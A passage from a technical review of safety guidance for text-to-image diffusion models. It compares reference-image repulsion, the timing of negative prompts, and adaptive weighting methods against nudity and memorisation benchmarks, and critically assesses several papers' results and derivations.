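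| Method, on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 79.7% | 80.9% | 96.2% |
| Safe latent diffusion | 48.1% | 62.9% | 88.1% |
| with Safe Denoiser | 35.4% | 52.6% | 48.1% |
| with Safety-Guided Flow | 22.8% | 35.3% | 29.7% |
| SAFREE | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% |
| with Safe Denoiser | 12.7% | 20.7% | 46.9% |
| with Safety-Guided Flow | 5.1% | 16.4% | 42.3% |

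Adding the images to safe latent diffusion helps most on MMA-Diffusion, whose prompts contain no explicit words for nudity. Kim and colleagues argue that such prompts give text-based methods little to act on, while their own method uses the partly formed image. This is plausible, but adding the images to SAFREE lowered the share of successful prompts by slightly fewer percentage points on MMA-Diffusion than on the other two sets. The word lists may explain part of the difference, since safe latent diffusion ran with its broad list while SAFREE had terms specific to nudity. A short list of sexual terms might have given safe latent diffusion some of the gain that came from adding the images. Without either text method, Safe Denoiser still let 63.3% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts succeed.

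To suppress several harms at once, Kim and colleagues used 3,000 reference images from all the I2P categories, but the gains were small. With safe latent diffusion, Q16's estimate of the average probability of an inappropriate image fell from 0.170 to 0.151, though it rose slightly for hate and shocking content. Mixing harms may make a set of reference images less effective, much as it does a list of words.

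### Keeping a fixed distance from each image

Shielded Diffusion uses a simpler rule. Kirchhof, Thornton and colleagues (2024), in *Shielded Diffusion*, draw a ball of radius $r$, called a shield, around each reference image $z_k$. If the estimate of the finished image, $\hat x_0$, falls inside a shield, the sampler moves it straight out to the surface:

$$\hat x_0 \;\leftarrow\; \hat x_0 + \sum_k \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{r}{\lVert \hat x_0 - z_k\rVert} - 1\right)(\hat x_0 - z_k)$$

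With a radius of 60 and a distance of 40, the factor is 60/40 − 1 = 0.5. The estimate moves by 0.5 × 40 = 20, so it ends up exactly 60 away. An estimate outside every shield doesn't change. The guarantee holds only if the shields don't overlap, because leaving one could otherwise mean entering another.

The right radius depends on the model. Kirchhof and colleagues generate a batch of images, measure the median distance between them in the latent space, and try radii from zero to twice that distance. They chose radii from 20 to 200 for making images more varied.

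In their largest test, which measured copying, they shielded all 1.2 million ImageNet training images and generated 50,000 new ones with EDMv2, a model trained on ImageNet. Without shields, 7.60% of the generated images came within a distance of 60 of a training image, and many of these were near copies. With shields, the share fell to 0.16%, but the time per image rose from 2.43 to 13.54 seconds because the software had to search for nearby references. A faster search cut the time to 4.63 seconds, with 1.08% of images still within that distance.

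Discarding bad images and trying again, which Kirchhof and colleagues dismiss as wasteful, would take only about 1.08 attempts per accepted image at a failure rate of 7.6%. Each attempt would need one search at the end, which takes far less computation than searching at every step. Shields make more sense for prompts that reproduce the same training image almost every time.

*Safety-Guided Flow* also tested memorisation. It fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 until the model copied its training images, then used those images as references. The 95th-percentile similarity score for generated images fell from 0.437 to 0.328.

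### What reference images require

A developer can write a list of words in a minute but has to collect and check reference images. Kim and colleagues generated theirs with the model they wanted to protect and kept those that NudeNet rated as nude with a probability above 0.6. This is practical because the references then resemble the model's actual failures. The researchers also point out that a company can reuse the images it trained its filters on. However, a company generally can't lawfully hold a reference set of sexual images of children.

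A set of 515 images compressed for Stable Diffusion 1.4 takes up only about 17 megabytes at two bytes per number. But anyone with the decoder can turn those numbers back into pictures, so the file is still a collection of pornography and needs the same protection as the originals. Releasing it with open software would release the images too. A model with a different encoder needs a newly encoded set, so the developer has to keep the originals or collect new ones.

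The biggest difficulty with reference images is coverage. The word "nudity" draws on everything the model has learned about nudity, in any pose or style, while a reference image mainly affects pictures close to it. Kirchhof and colleagues found that distance in the latent space reflects colour and composition more than meaning. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the attack success rate fell as they added reference images, up to all 515. Even 1,000 may be too few for a very broad concept. When they used 1,000 photographs of women as references to stop a face generator from producing women, the share of women fell only from 64.0% to 55.6%.

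Stronger repulsion can damage images of other subjects. Kim and colleagues also tried to remove Chihuahuas from an ImageNet model that can generate 1,000 classes. Safe Denoiser and Shielded Diffusion both removed them completely, but the share of images from the other 999 classes that a classifier recognised fell from 76% to 14% with Safe Denoiser, and to 1% with Shielded Diffusion at a very large radius.

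Images therefore seem best suited to narrow targets. Stable Diffusion 1.4 imitated Edvard Munch's *The Scream* when given a prompt that mentioned Barbie and famous paintings but not Munch. Using just four versions of the painting as references, Safe Denoiser suppressed the style and kept Barbie. A negative prompt naming the painting might also have worked, and would have been easier to try first. For a broad harm such as nudity, I would start with a short list of words and add reference images only if tests show failures that better wording doesn't fix.

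## Choosing the denoising steps at which to apply it

An image's layout forms before its details, so the same guidance has different effects at different steps. Researchers disagree about which steps matter most. Ban and colleagues found that a negative prompt does little in the first few steps and can even backfire, so they start it later. Kim and colleagues, who developed Safety-Guided Flow, argue that guidance must be strong at the start and then fade.

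### When a negative prompt takes hold

Ban and colleagues examined the cross-attention maps of Stable Diffusion 2 over 30 denoising steps. These maps show how strongly each word acts on each part of the latent image. When a prompt asked for a woman with glasses, the map for "glasses" focused on her head within the first four steps. When "glasses" was in the negative prompt instead, its map did not reach the right place until the eighth step.

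They call this the delayed effect. At each step, the network processes the prompt and the negative prompt separately, and their predictions are combined only afterward, by subtraction. The negative prompt therefore gets no direct information about where the prompt will put a face, and its attention map can locate the face only once one appears in the latent image.

To measure the delay, they divided the attention for the negative word by the attention for the most closely related word in the prompt:

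$$r_t = \frac{\sum_k \lVert F_k(\text{glasses})\rVert}{\sum_k \lVert F_k(\text{woman})\rVert}$$

Here $F_k$ is the word's attention map in layer $k$ at step $t$. They averaged the results over ten random seeds for each pair of prompts. For nouns, the ratio starts near 1, peaks at step 5 and then falls, because the object is disappearing and leaves less for the word to match. For adjectives, it levels off around step 10, because an object such as a coin has to take shape before "rusty" can apply to it.

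Ban and colleagues think that when the prompt's prediction and the negative prompt's prediction contain an object at the same position, subtracting the second cancels the object. For this to work, the two predictions must coincide before the object is finished. In a successful attempt to remove a potted plant, the negative word's attention reached the plant between steps 4 and 7. In a failed attempt, it reached the plant at step 8, when the plant was almost complete, and the guidance changed only fine details.

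### How an early negative prompt can create an object

Ban and colleagues describe a strange effect they call reverse activation, in which a negative prompt applied only in the earliest steps can produce the object it was meant to exclude. In one example, the prompt alone produced a person without glasses, but using "glasses" as a negative prompt for just the first three steps produced a person with glasses.

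They explain this with the energy of an image, which is low for images that are likely under the model. A clear blue sky has low energy, and so does a sky with a sharp Eiffel Tower in it. A sky with a blurry, half-formed tower is unlikely, so its energy is high. To get from an empty sky to a tower, the sampler has to pass through these high-energy images, and without a prompt for a tower it normally returns to the empty sky.

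A negative prompt for a tower steers the image away from towers, but an empty sky has no tower to cancel. The subtraction can then leave a tower-shaped trace, because a shape stands out from a plain background whether the sampler adds it or subtracts it. The model's ordinary prediction begins to steer the image toward a tower, which Ban and colleagues call the inducing effect. The negative prompt suppresses the tower while it stays on, but if it stops after a few steps, the model keeps steering toward a tower and one appears.

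They tested the inducing effect on five pairs of prompts with ten seeds each. At every step, they measured how much of the prompt's noise prediction lay along the negative prompt's:

$$P = \frac{\langle \epsilon(p), \epsilon(n)\rangle}{\lVert\epsilon(n)\rVert^2}\,\epsilon(n)$$

This component was larger when the negative prompt was active, as the account predicts. They also tested whether the pull would persist (the "momentum effect") by comparing the noise predictions at consecutive steps. The cosine similarity was as high as 99.5% during the first 25 steps.

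Neither test isolates the object well. Early in sampling, most of any noise prediction describes the random noise in the image, which is the same for both texts and changes little from one step to the next. If the part concerning the tower were 5% as long as the rest and at right angles to it, that part could reverse completely between two steps and the cosine would still be 99.5%. Comparing differences from the empty-prompt prediction would have been a better test. The example images show that reverse activation happens, but Ban and colleagues don't report how often. Their explanation remains a reasonable guess.

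### Removing an object with a third of the steps

Ban and colleagues then varied the starting step and counted how many consecutive guided steps they needed to remove an object. This count follows a U-shaped curve, with its lowest point when guidance starts around step 5. For one pair of prompts, they needed about ten guided steps when starting at step 1 and about four when starting at step 6. When they started after step 11, they could no longer remove the object.

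In that example, removal finished at nearly the same point either way, at step 10 or step 9. Guidance during the early steps contributed little, but it did not prevent the removal. The removal depended on the guidance being on between roughly steps 6 and 10.

In the main experiment, the researchers compared applying the negative prompt only at steps 5 to 15 with applying it at every step. They generated images for 1,000 captions from each of six datasets, using five seeds per caption. GPT-4V, a model that can interpret images, listed the objects in them. The researchers then generated the images again with one of the listed objects as the negative prompt. GPT-4V judged whether the object was gone and which method kept the image closer to the original. People also judged the images.

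| Judge | Object removed, all steps | Object removed, steps 5 to 15 | Shorter window closer to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 63.5% | 54.2% | 82.8% |
| People | 80.4% | 65.1% | 88.5% |

The paper's caption labels the two removal columns the other way round. But it also gives the shorter window's success rate as 85% of the all-step rate. Since 54.2 is 85% of 63.5, the lower figure must belong to the shorter window.

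This trade-off is good for someone who wants the same picture without a lamp, but poor for a safety filter. Failures rose from 36.5% to 45.8% as judged by GPT-4V, and from about 20% to 35% as judged by people. Ban and colleagues' results therefore support a late start for preserving the layout, but not for suppressing as much as possible.

### The argument for guiding from the start

To decide when Safety-Guided Flow should push an image away from its unsafe references, Kim and colleagues borrow a tool from robotics called a control barrier function. This is a function $h(x)$ that is positive where $x$ is safe, negative where it is unsafe, and zero on the boundary. With time $s$ running from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished image), the image moves according to

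$$\frac{dx}{ds} = f(s,x) + \beta(s)\,\nabla E(x)$$

Here $f$ is the model's own motion, $E$ increases away from the reference images, and $\beta$ is the guidance strength. Kim and colleagues make two assumptions about the region near the boundary. The guidance raises $h$ at a rate of at least $\mu\beta$, for some positive number $\mu$, and the model's own motion changes $h$ at a rate of at most $L|h|$. From these they derive

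$$\frac{dh}{ds} \ge L\,h + \mu\,\beta(s)$$

For a constant $L$, solving this up to a deadline $s_c$ gives

$$h(s_c) \ge e^{L s_c}\,h(0) + \mu\int_0^{s_c} e^{L(s_c-u)}\,\beta(u)\,du$$

A push at time $u$ has weight $e^{L(s_c-u)}$, which is largest at the start. With $L = 5$ and a deadline of $s_c = 0.4$, the weight is 7.4 at time 0 and 1.6 at time 0.3. An early push has more effect because the model's own motion then amplifies it. Guidance can stop after the deadline if the model alone would not carry a safe image back into the unsafe region. Kim and colleagues call the period before the deadline the critical window.

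However, the inequality follows from the two assumptions only on the unsafe side, where $h$ is negative. On the safe side, the model may pull the image back toward the boundary at a rate of up to $L h$, so the guaranteed bound is

$$\frac{dh}{ds} \ge -L\,h + \mu\,\beta(s)$$

The weight becomes $e^{-L(s_c-u)}$, which is largest for the latest push. In the worst case, then, guidance is best applied early to get an image out of the unsafe region and late to keep a margin once it is out.

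The argument also uses the same boundary at every noise level, though it is hard to see how pure noise could be safe or unsafe. A hostile prompt could easily break the condition for stopping, since it keeps pulling toward unsafe content after the guidance ends. Kim and colleagues mention that the model's own motion can dominate on MMA-Diffusion, the hardest of their prompt sets. The argument makes early guidance plausible, but the case for it depends mainly on experiments.

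Kim and colleagues ran a toy experiment on two-dimensional points that form a ring of eight clusters, one of which the guidance has to avoid. They compared guidance over the whole run with guidance over the first half, and measured how far the samples were from the correct distribution over the other seven clusters. The squared Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far points must move to turn one distribution into the other, was 1.009 for the whole run and 0.937 for the first half. Stopping early reduced the distance by only 7%, and they report a single figure for each setting.

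### What happens to images when the window changes

The main image experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 steps and three sets of hostile prompts meant to produce nudity. Kim and colleagues ran Safety-Guided Flow together with the text safeguard SAFREE and varied the window in three ways. They lengthened it at constant strength, lengthened it while reducing the strength to keep the total the same, and moved a window of fixed length to later steps.

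On all three prompt sets, the attack success rate was lowest when guidance covered only the first 20% or 40% of the denoising steps. It rose when guidance lasted longer or started later. In some example images, nudity was absent with a short guidance window but returned with a longer one. Kim and colleagues attribute this to instability from prolonged guidance. They found a similar pattern when they repeated the tests with Safe Denoiser.

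Long windows may do less harm at the strength behind the paper's main results for nudity, a coefficient of 0.0015. The constant-strength tests used 0.03, which is 20 times as high, and even in the test with a fixed total, the longest window had a coefficient of about 0.006. This weakens the result for long windows more than the finding that later windows work worse, because the later windows had the same length and strength as the early one.

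The tests also don't show how well brief guidance works without a second safeguard. SAFREE applies the filtered text on its own schedule, so it may still have been protecting the sampler after Safety-Guided Flow stopped.

Kim and colleagues got different results in their memorisation test with Stable Diffusion 2.1, which they ran with windows of several lengths at a constant strength. The similarity column again shows the 95th-percentile score.

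| Guided part of the run | Similarity to training images | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.437 | 41.19 | 31.78 |
| First 20% | 0.338 | 32.44 | 30.93 |
| First 40% | 0.328 | 35.66 | 30.93 |
| First 60% | 0.334 | 36.97 | 31.15 |
| First 80% | 0.324 | 40.35 | 31.32 |
| First 95% | 0.317 | 43.07 | 31.35 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 0.328 for the first 20%.) Applying guidance during only the first fifth of the run achieves most of the reduction in copying. Continuing to the end reduces copying slightly more, so longer guidance doesn't always suppress less. The main drawback is lower image quality, with FID rising from 32.44 to 43.07.

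Guidance also reduced image quality in a newer model, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Kim and colleagues used reference images to make its pictures of ImageNet classes more varied. The FID rose from 29.77 without guidance to 31.81 with guidance in the first 22% of the run and 36.81 with guidance throughout. Extending guidance to the whole run added very little variety.

The newest evidence is less favourable to stopping early. *Decoupled Safety Control* describes a method that adjusts its correction to the current state of the image and starts fading that correction only after 72% of the run. On MMA-Diffusion with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SAFREE, attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time against this method, compared with 42.3% against Safety-Guided Flow. Five annotators who didn't know which method had made each image rated 13.1% of this method's images unsafe, compared with 47.9% of Safety-Guided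 Flow's. Image quality on harmless captions was no worse, with an FID of 20.95 compared with 23.73.

This comparison shows that guidance can continue well past the middle of the run without the damage that Kim and colleagues observed, at least when the sampler keeps checking whether a correction is appropriate. It doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the two methods also differ in the direction and strength of their guidance.

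### How much of the disagreement is real

The papers disagree partly because their runs differ in length. One set of experiments used 30 steps with Stable Diffusion 2 and the other used 50 with Stable Diffusion 1.4, so "step 10" is a third of the way through one run and a fifth of the way through the other. The table gives each window as a share of the run, which makes the windows roughly comparable if both samplers space their steps evenly over the noise levels used in training, as samplers for these models commonly do.

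| Method | Signal | Guided part of the run | In a run of 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban and colleagues' window | Text | 13% to 50% | Steps 8 to 25 |
| Safety-Guided Flow, main nudity test | Reference images | First 40% | Steps 1 to 20 |
| Safe Denoiser | Reference images | First 22% | Steps 1 to 11 |
| *Decoupled Safety Control* | Text | Up to 72%, then fading | Steps 1 to 36, then fading |

The windows overlap considerably. Ban and colleagues' guidance is "late" only relative to the very first steps, and it ends halfway through the run. Ban and colleagues agree with Kim and colleagues that guidance confined to the second half comes too late. The two groups disagree only about the first 13% of the run, or about seven steps out of 50.

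Kim and colleagues' tests don't settle that point. When they varied the window's length, every window began at the first step, and when they moved the window, it covered only a fifth of the run. No window skipped the first seven steps and then continued to the middle. Ban and colleagues compared guiding all 30 steps with using a shorter window that skipped the first four, but that window also left out the whole second half, so either change could have caused the drop in removals.

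Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Set You Straight*, provide evidence closer to the disputed steps. They worked with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 50 steps, and reversed the direction of classifier-free guidance partway through:

$$\hat\epsilon = \begin{cases} \epsilon(\varnothing) + s\,\big(\epsilon(p) - \epsilon(\varnothing)\big) & \text{before the switch} \\ \epsilon(\varnothing) - s\,\big(\epsilon(p) - \epsilon(\varnothing)\big) & \text{after the switch} \end{cases}$$

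The sampler first moves toward the prompt and then away from it. Switching direction after 5 steps ruined the structure of the image. Switching after 15 steps changed attributes such as a person's age or occupation and kept the image looking natural. Switching after 25 steps changed only fine details.

Li and colleagues built a weight-editing method on this idea, training the model to make the switch itself. They describe the method as acting in the middle and late stages, but they chose rather early switch points. The model switches after 3 steps for artistic styles, 7 for nudity and 10 for celebrities. The switch for nudity comes 14% of the way through the run, almost exactly where Ban and colleagues' window begins.

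They also compared training against the concept at all steps with training against it only after the switch, using 100 celebrities to erase and 100 to keep. Without the method's other safeguards, a face classifier still recognised 1.9% of the erased celebrities and 77.9% of the kept ones after all-step training. After late-step training, it recognised 3.1% and 80.9%. Skipping the early steps preserved more and erased slightly less, the same trade-off as in Ban and colleagues' experiment. However, a result from retraining may not carry over exactly to guidance during sampling.

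The difference in goals therefore explains much of the disagreement. Ban and colleagues want to remove a lamp without changing the rest of the room, so they count any change to the layout as damage. A safety provider may want the layout to change when a prompt leads to a pornographic scene, because the poses and framing are part of the problem and the early steps determine them. When the unsafe content is a small detail, such as a blood stain on a shirt, the provider's goal is much closer to Ban and colleagues'. The warm-up settings of safe latent diffusion reflect the same trade-off, since its strongest setting has no warm-up.

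The type of negative signal also matters, mainly in the late steps. Kim and colleagues report that Safe Denoiser's weighted average of reference images acts as structural noise once the sampler is working on details. With a negative prompt, the network makes a new prediction for the current image at every step, so there is less reason to expect the same damage from applying it late.

But the type of signal doesn't explain why early guidance works. Yu and Moon use text, and they also want safety guidance to be strong in the early steps and weaker later, because prompts have most of their influence early. Reference images may have one advantage in the first steps, because a word's attention map has to find its object before the subtraction can cancel that object, while guidance from a reference image doesn't need this match. Nobody seems to have tested this by running both signals over the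 same steps on the same prompts.

Both sets of results fit the argument by Koulischer and colleagues that guidance should ideally act at the steps that determine what kind of content the image will show, because at other steps it only reduces variety. The setting of an image, such as a bedroom or a street, is probably determined earlier than details such as whether a person wears glasses. If so, no single window of steps can be right for every concept.

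### A rule of thumb

When text guidance is used to suppress an unsafe scene, a sensible default is to apply it from the first step until at least the middle of the run (step 25 of 50). This covers the steps that both sides consider important. Continuing to the end is more cautious against hostile prompts, and stopping earlier makes sense only if tests show that the later steps damage images without making them safer.

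Guidance with reference images needs a shorter window. The first 20% to 40% of the run is a good starting point, preferably combined with a text-based safeguard. To remove a detail while keeping the rest of the picture, developers can apply text guidance from about 15% of the run to the midpoint, but they should expect more failures than with guidance throughout.

The one schedule to avoid with a text negative prompt is applying it only for the first few steps. Reverse activation occurred when the negative prompt stopped after three of 30 steps, before it had taken effect. In Ban and colleagues' timing example, guidance that began at the first step had to continue for a third of the run to remove the object, so stopping after the first fifth, as some reference-image methods do, would have been too soon.

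These numbers come mostly from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, and the safety tests mostly cover nudity. *VSF* (2025) found only three earlier studies of negative guidance that changes during sampling. Developers should convert any window to a share of the run before using it with a different number of steps, and recheck it if the new sampler spaces its noise levels differently. The rule can't work in a four-step sampler, because the first step alone covers a quarter of the run.

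## Making the guidance act only when the concept appears

A fixed window applies negative guidance at the same steps for every image, whether or not the concept is appearing. The posterior odds in the exact rule from Koulischer and colleagues would avoid this, but the sampler has to estimate them or find another sign that the concept is appearing. This sign can come from the noise predictions, a classifier's output on the half-finished image, the prompt, or the network's attention maps.

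### Updating a probability at every step

Dynamic negative guidance (DNG), the method that Koulischer and colleagues built on their rule, gets the posterior from quantities the sampler already computes. It assumes a sampler that adds a little fresh random noise at each step. The noise prediction fixes the mean of the next image, and the random noise scatters the actual image around that mean with variance $\sigma^2$. Predicting with and without the concept gives two means, $\mu(n)$ and $\mu(\varnothing)$. If the next image $x_{t-1}$ lands nearer to $\mu(n)$, the concept has become more likely. Bayes' rule turns this into an update:

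$$\log p(n \mid x_{t-1}) = \log p(n \mid x_t) + \frac{D}{2\sigma^2}, \qquad D = \lVert x_{t-1} - \mu(\varnothing)\rVert^2 - \lVert x_{t-1} - \mu(n)\rVert^2$$

Suppose an "image" is a single number, with invented values of 0 for $\mu(\varnothing)$, 0.2 for $\mu(n)$ and 0.1 for $\sigma$. If the next image is 0.15, $D$ is 0.0225 − 0.0025 = 0.02. The logarithm of the posterior rises by 1, so a posterior of 0.01 becomes about 0.027. If the next image is 0 instead, the logarithm falls by 2 and the posterior drops from 0.01 to about 0.0014.

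The guidance depends on the posterior, which depends on where the guidance sends the image. The sampler avoids this circularity by using the posterior from before the step, so the weight always lags by one step.

In practice the plain update is lopsided. A network that has only learned cats makes terrible predictions for a forming truck, while the unconditional network copes with both. One harmless step can therefore cut the posterior drastically, but a clearly unsafe step raises it only slightly. Since each update multiplies the previous value, a posterior that collapses early may take many steps to recover. Koulischer and colleagues add three corrections:

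$$p \leftarrow \text{clamp}\left(p \cdot \exp\frac{\tau D + \delta}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The temperature $\tau$, set to about 0.2, shrinks every change and so dampens random fluctuations. The offset $\delta$ is two or three orders of magnitude smaller. When the two networks' predictions differ greatly, $D$ outweighs the offset, but when they are similar, the offset raises the posterior. The clamp keeps the posterior between a minimum, from which it can still recover, and a maximum, which must be below 1. Without the maximum, an overestimate could make the odds enormous. If the posterior exceeded 1, the odds would turn negative and steer the image toward the concept.

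### Removing a class from CIFAR-10

The main test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten equally common classes. Koulischer and colleagues took a model trained on all ten classes and guided it away from one class at a time (airplanes, cars, birds or cats). A second model, trained only on that class, supplied the unwanted prediction. They used a classifier to count how many images of the forbidden class remained. In the ideal result, the forbidden class never appears and the other nine appear equally often. They measured how far the output was from this ideal with the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions.

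Koulischer and colleagues repeated this over a range of strengths for DNG, a constant weight and safe latent diffusion. Where few forbidden images remained, DNG kept the remaining classes better balanced and had a better FID than the other two methods, for all four classes. With looser settings, safe latent diffusion had the better FID, but about 3% of its images still showed the forbidden class, down from 10% without guidance. They suggest that this advantage arises because safe latent diffusion can change part of an image, while DNG applies one weight to the whole image.

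The settings depart from the theory. The starting posterior was 0.01, although each class makes up a tenth of the data, and the extra multiplier $\lambda_0$ was around 5, where the derivation calls for 1. The low starting posterior keeps the guidance nearly off at first, and the large multiplier strengthens it once evidence builds up. The removal also isn't perfectly selective. Removing zeros from a model of handwritten digits made ones and sevens too common, and twos and fives, which look more like zeros, too rare.

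CIFAR-10 is also an easy test, because each class has clear boundaries and its own network. For text prompts, Koulischer and colleagues ran only a small test on Stable Diffusion 2, with five prompts that imply an object without naming it. The posterior was orders of magnitude lower for an unrelated negative prompt than for a related one, so the guidance switched off when the negative prompt was unrelated. The step at which the guidance peaked varied with the prompt. However, they tuned the settings for each prompt and did not measure whether the unwanted object was gone. They also warn that users lose some control, since raising the multiplier no longer guarantees a bigger change to the image.

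### Scoring the concept's presence

Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, also compare noise predictions, but they never turn the result into a probability. Their method (CRG) starts from the average of $\log p(n \mid x_0)$ over the finished images $x_0$ that a prompt produces. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log p(n \mid x_0) = \log p(n) + \log \frac{p(x_0 \mid n)}{p(x_0)}$$

The first term is the same for every prompt, so they drop it. Adding and subtracting $\log p(x_0 \mid p)$, where $p$ after the bar is the user's prompt, splits the rest into two averages:

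$$\text{presence} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(x_0 \mid p)}{p(x_0)}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(x_0 \mid p)}{p(x_0 \mid n)}\right]$$

The score combines two KL divergences. The first measures how far the prompt's images are from images in general, and the second measures how far they are from images of the concept. The score is high when the prompt's images are distinctive and close to the concept.

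A diffusion model makes both distances easy to estimate. Each denoising step draws from a Gaussian, and the divergence between two Gaussians of equal width is proportional to the squared distance between their means, which in turn is proportional to the squared distance between the noise predictions. So the evidence from one step is

$$e_t = \lVert \epsilon(p) - \epsilon(\varnothing)\rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon(p) - \epsilon(n)\rVert^2$$

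This evidence is positive when the prompt's prediction is nearer to the concept's than to the empty prompt's. If $d_p$ and $d_n$ are the directions of the prompt and the concept, as in Perp-Neg, the evidence equals $2\langle d_p, d_n\rangle - \lVert d_n\rVert^2$. It is therefore positive when the component of $d_p$ along $d_n$ is more than half as long as $d_n$. If the user types the forbidden text itself, the evidence is clearly positive, whereas the factor in safe latent diffusion drops to zero.

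The history term $H_t$ is the sum of the evidence from previous steps, with each step weighted by a factor $\kappa_t$ that depends on the noise level. Averaging the uncorrected DNG update over the random noise in a step gives exactly one term of this sum, so CRG has the same signal as DNG without the random fluctuations.

The history says little in the early steps, when there are few terms to add. Running the rest of the process at every step just to see where the image ends up would take far too long, so CRG uses the estimate of the finished image that each noise prediction implies. It treats the finished image as a Gaussian around that estimate, with a variance of $1/k$ times $(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t$. The noise-level factors then cancel, and the look-ahead comes to $k/2$ times the current evidence:

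$$P_t = \frac{k}{2}\,e_t + H_t$$

A larger $k$ means more trust in the estimate of the finished image. When Choi and colleagues cut $k$ from 16 to 2 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and lowered the threshold in proportion, the attack success rate on MMA-Diffusion rose from 16% to 39%.

### From the score to a weight

The sampler then looks for the smallest change to the noise prediction that brings the presence down to a threshold $\theta$:

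$$\min_{\epsilon^*}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \epsilon^* - \epsilon(p)\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_t(\epsilon^*) \le \theta$$

The squared terms in $\epsilon^*$ cancel in the evidence, so the presence is linear in $\epsilon^*$. Moving at right angles to $d_n$ doesn't change it at all, and subtracting $w\,d_n$ lowers it by $k\,w\,\lVert d_n\rVert^2$. The shortest route is therefore straight back along the concept's direction, with the weight

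$$w = \frac{P_t - \theta}{k\,\lVert d_n\rVert^2}$$

If the presence is at or below the threshold, the weight $w$ is zero and the prediction doesn't change. Otherwise, the sampler subtracts $\lambda_0\,w\,d_n$ from the prediction. Setting the multiplier $\lambda_0$ to 1 would bring the presence exactly to the threshold, but Choi and colleagues found that a larger value was more robust and chose 1.8 for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

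The table shows one step with their settings for that model ($k = 16$, $\theta = 30$) and invented predictions of two numbers each. The prediction is (0, 0) for the empty prompt and (2, 0) for the concept, so $d_n$ is (2, 0) and its squared length is 4.

| | Below the threshold | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt's prediction | (1.2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Evidence $e_t$ | 2.44 − 1.64 = 0.8 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
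| Look-ahead, $8e_t$ | 6.4 | 32 |
| History $H_t$ | 6 | 6 |
| Presence $P_t$ | 12.4 | 38 |
| Weight $w$ | 0 | 8 / (16 × 4) = 0.125 |
| Result with $\lambda_0 = 1$ | (1.2, 1) | (1.75, 1), presence 30 |
| Result with $\lambda_0 = 1.8$ | (1.2, 1) | (1.55, 1), presence 23.6 |

The second number never changes, because it doesn't depend on the concept. The history can also determine whether the sampler applies the guidance. If the history were 26 instead of 6, the presence in the first column would be 32.4, and the sampler would apply the guidance with a weight of 0.0375.

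To check the score, Choi and colleagues compared it with NudeNet's confidence on images from hostile and harmless prompts. The two rose together in a scatter plot, though the paper gives no correlation. They also used the score to choose the wording. They kept seven of the terms from two earlier methods, including "Nudity", "Erotic Art" and "Sexual Acts", because these scored high on hostile images. The new list also improved suppression in those methods, so the score seems useful to developers even if they only use it to test word lists.

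Lowering the threshold suppresses more unsafe content but also changes more harmless images, and the right value depends on the model. Choi and colleagues used 75 for SDXL and 0 for Stable Diffusion 3. For Stable Diffusion 3 they also set $k$ to 1024, which probably makes the look-ahead outweigh the history almost completely.

To handle two concepts, CRG applies one correction after the other. If the concepts' directions partly oppose each other, the second correction can undo some of the first. Xiang and colleagues found signs of such opposition between categories of harm. The effect appears small for nudity and violence, since adding the correction for violence raised the attack success rates for nudity by only one to four percentage points.

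### The case against posterior odds

Choi and colleagues' first objection to DNG's weight is that it is too sensitive to errors when the posterior is close to 1. The weight follows the odds, which are 49 at a posterior of 0.98 and 99 at 0.99, so an error of 0.01 in the estimate can roughly double the push. CRG's weight grows linearly with the excess presence, so an error changes it only in proportion.

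The second objection is that open-ended text has no clear opposite. In CIFAR-10, "not an airplane" means one of nine other classes, but "not nudity" covers nearly everything else a picture could show. Choi and colleagues argue that this leaves the posterior without a proper scale. In their tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the posterior rarely came near 1, so the weight stayed close to zero and the guidance did little. Raising the multiplier from 1 to 10 did not help. Raising the temperature to 1.5 helped, but left some harmless images saturated or blurred. Capping the weight reduced that damage but let more nudity through.

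The experiment is more convincing than the argument. DNG's formula doesn't need a coherent opposite, because $1 - p(n \mid x)$ is the probability that the concept is absent. The real problem with text prompts is that they don't provide a value for $p(n)$, the share of images that show the concept, which DNG needs as its starting point. CRG drops that term but sets a threshold by experiment, which is largely the same guess in another form. The three models have different thresholds, which suggests that developers have to guess again for each model.

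The comparison also used Choi and colleagues' own version of DNG, because the original way of combining the prompt with the concept gave them little benefit. At the higher temperature, this version let through slightly fewer MMA-Diffusion prompts than CRG, but more on the other nudity tests. CRG still looks like the better starting point for text prompts, mainly because its weight behaves predictably when the evidence is strong.

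### Asking a classifier about the unfinished image

Noise predictions reflect only what the generator associates with a word like "nudity". In *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Na, Kang and colleagues (2025) instead use a safety function $g$ that is separate from the generator. At a given step, the software estimates the finished image and applies $g$ to it. For nudity, $g$ is minus the sum of NudeNet's confidence scores for exposed body parts. For violence, it is minus the CLIP similarity between the image and a text about violence.

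If the score calls for action, the software computes how each number in the prompt's text vectors $c$ affects it and shifts the vectors toward a safer result:

$$c \leftarrow c + \rho\,\nabla_c\, g\big(\hat x_0(x_t, c)\big)$$

Here $\hat x_0$ is the estimate of the finished image and $\rho$ sets the size of the shift. The network then predicts the noise again with the new vectors. An update happens only when the safety score crosses a threshold, and a second setting limits the share of steps at which the software checks the score. This isn't strictly negative guidance, because the sampler doesn't subtract a prediction for the concept.

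Na and colleagues advise against using the same gradient to move the noisy image directly, because a classifier's score is rarely an exact probability. In their test on two-dimensional points, with a score that ranked the points correctly but had the wrong shape, moving the points directly took them further from the correct distribution than shifting the condition did. A shifted text vector still has to act through the generator, which presumably limits how unnatural the image can become.

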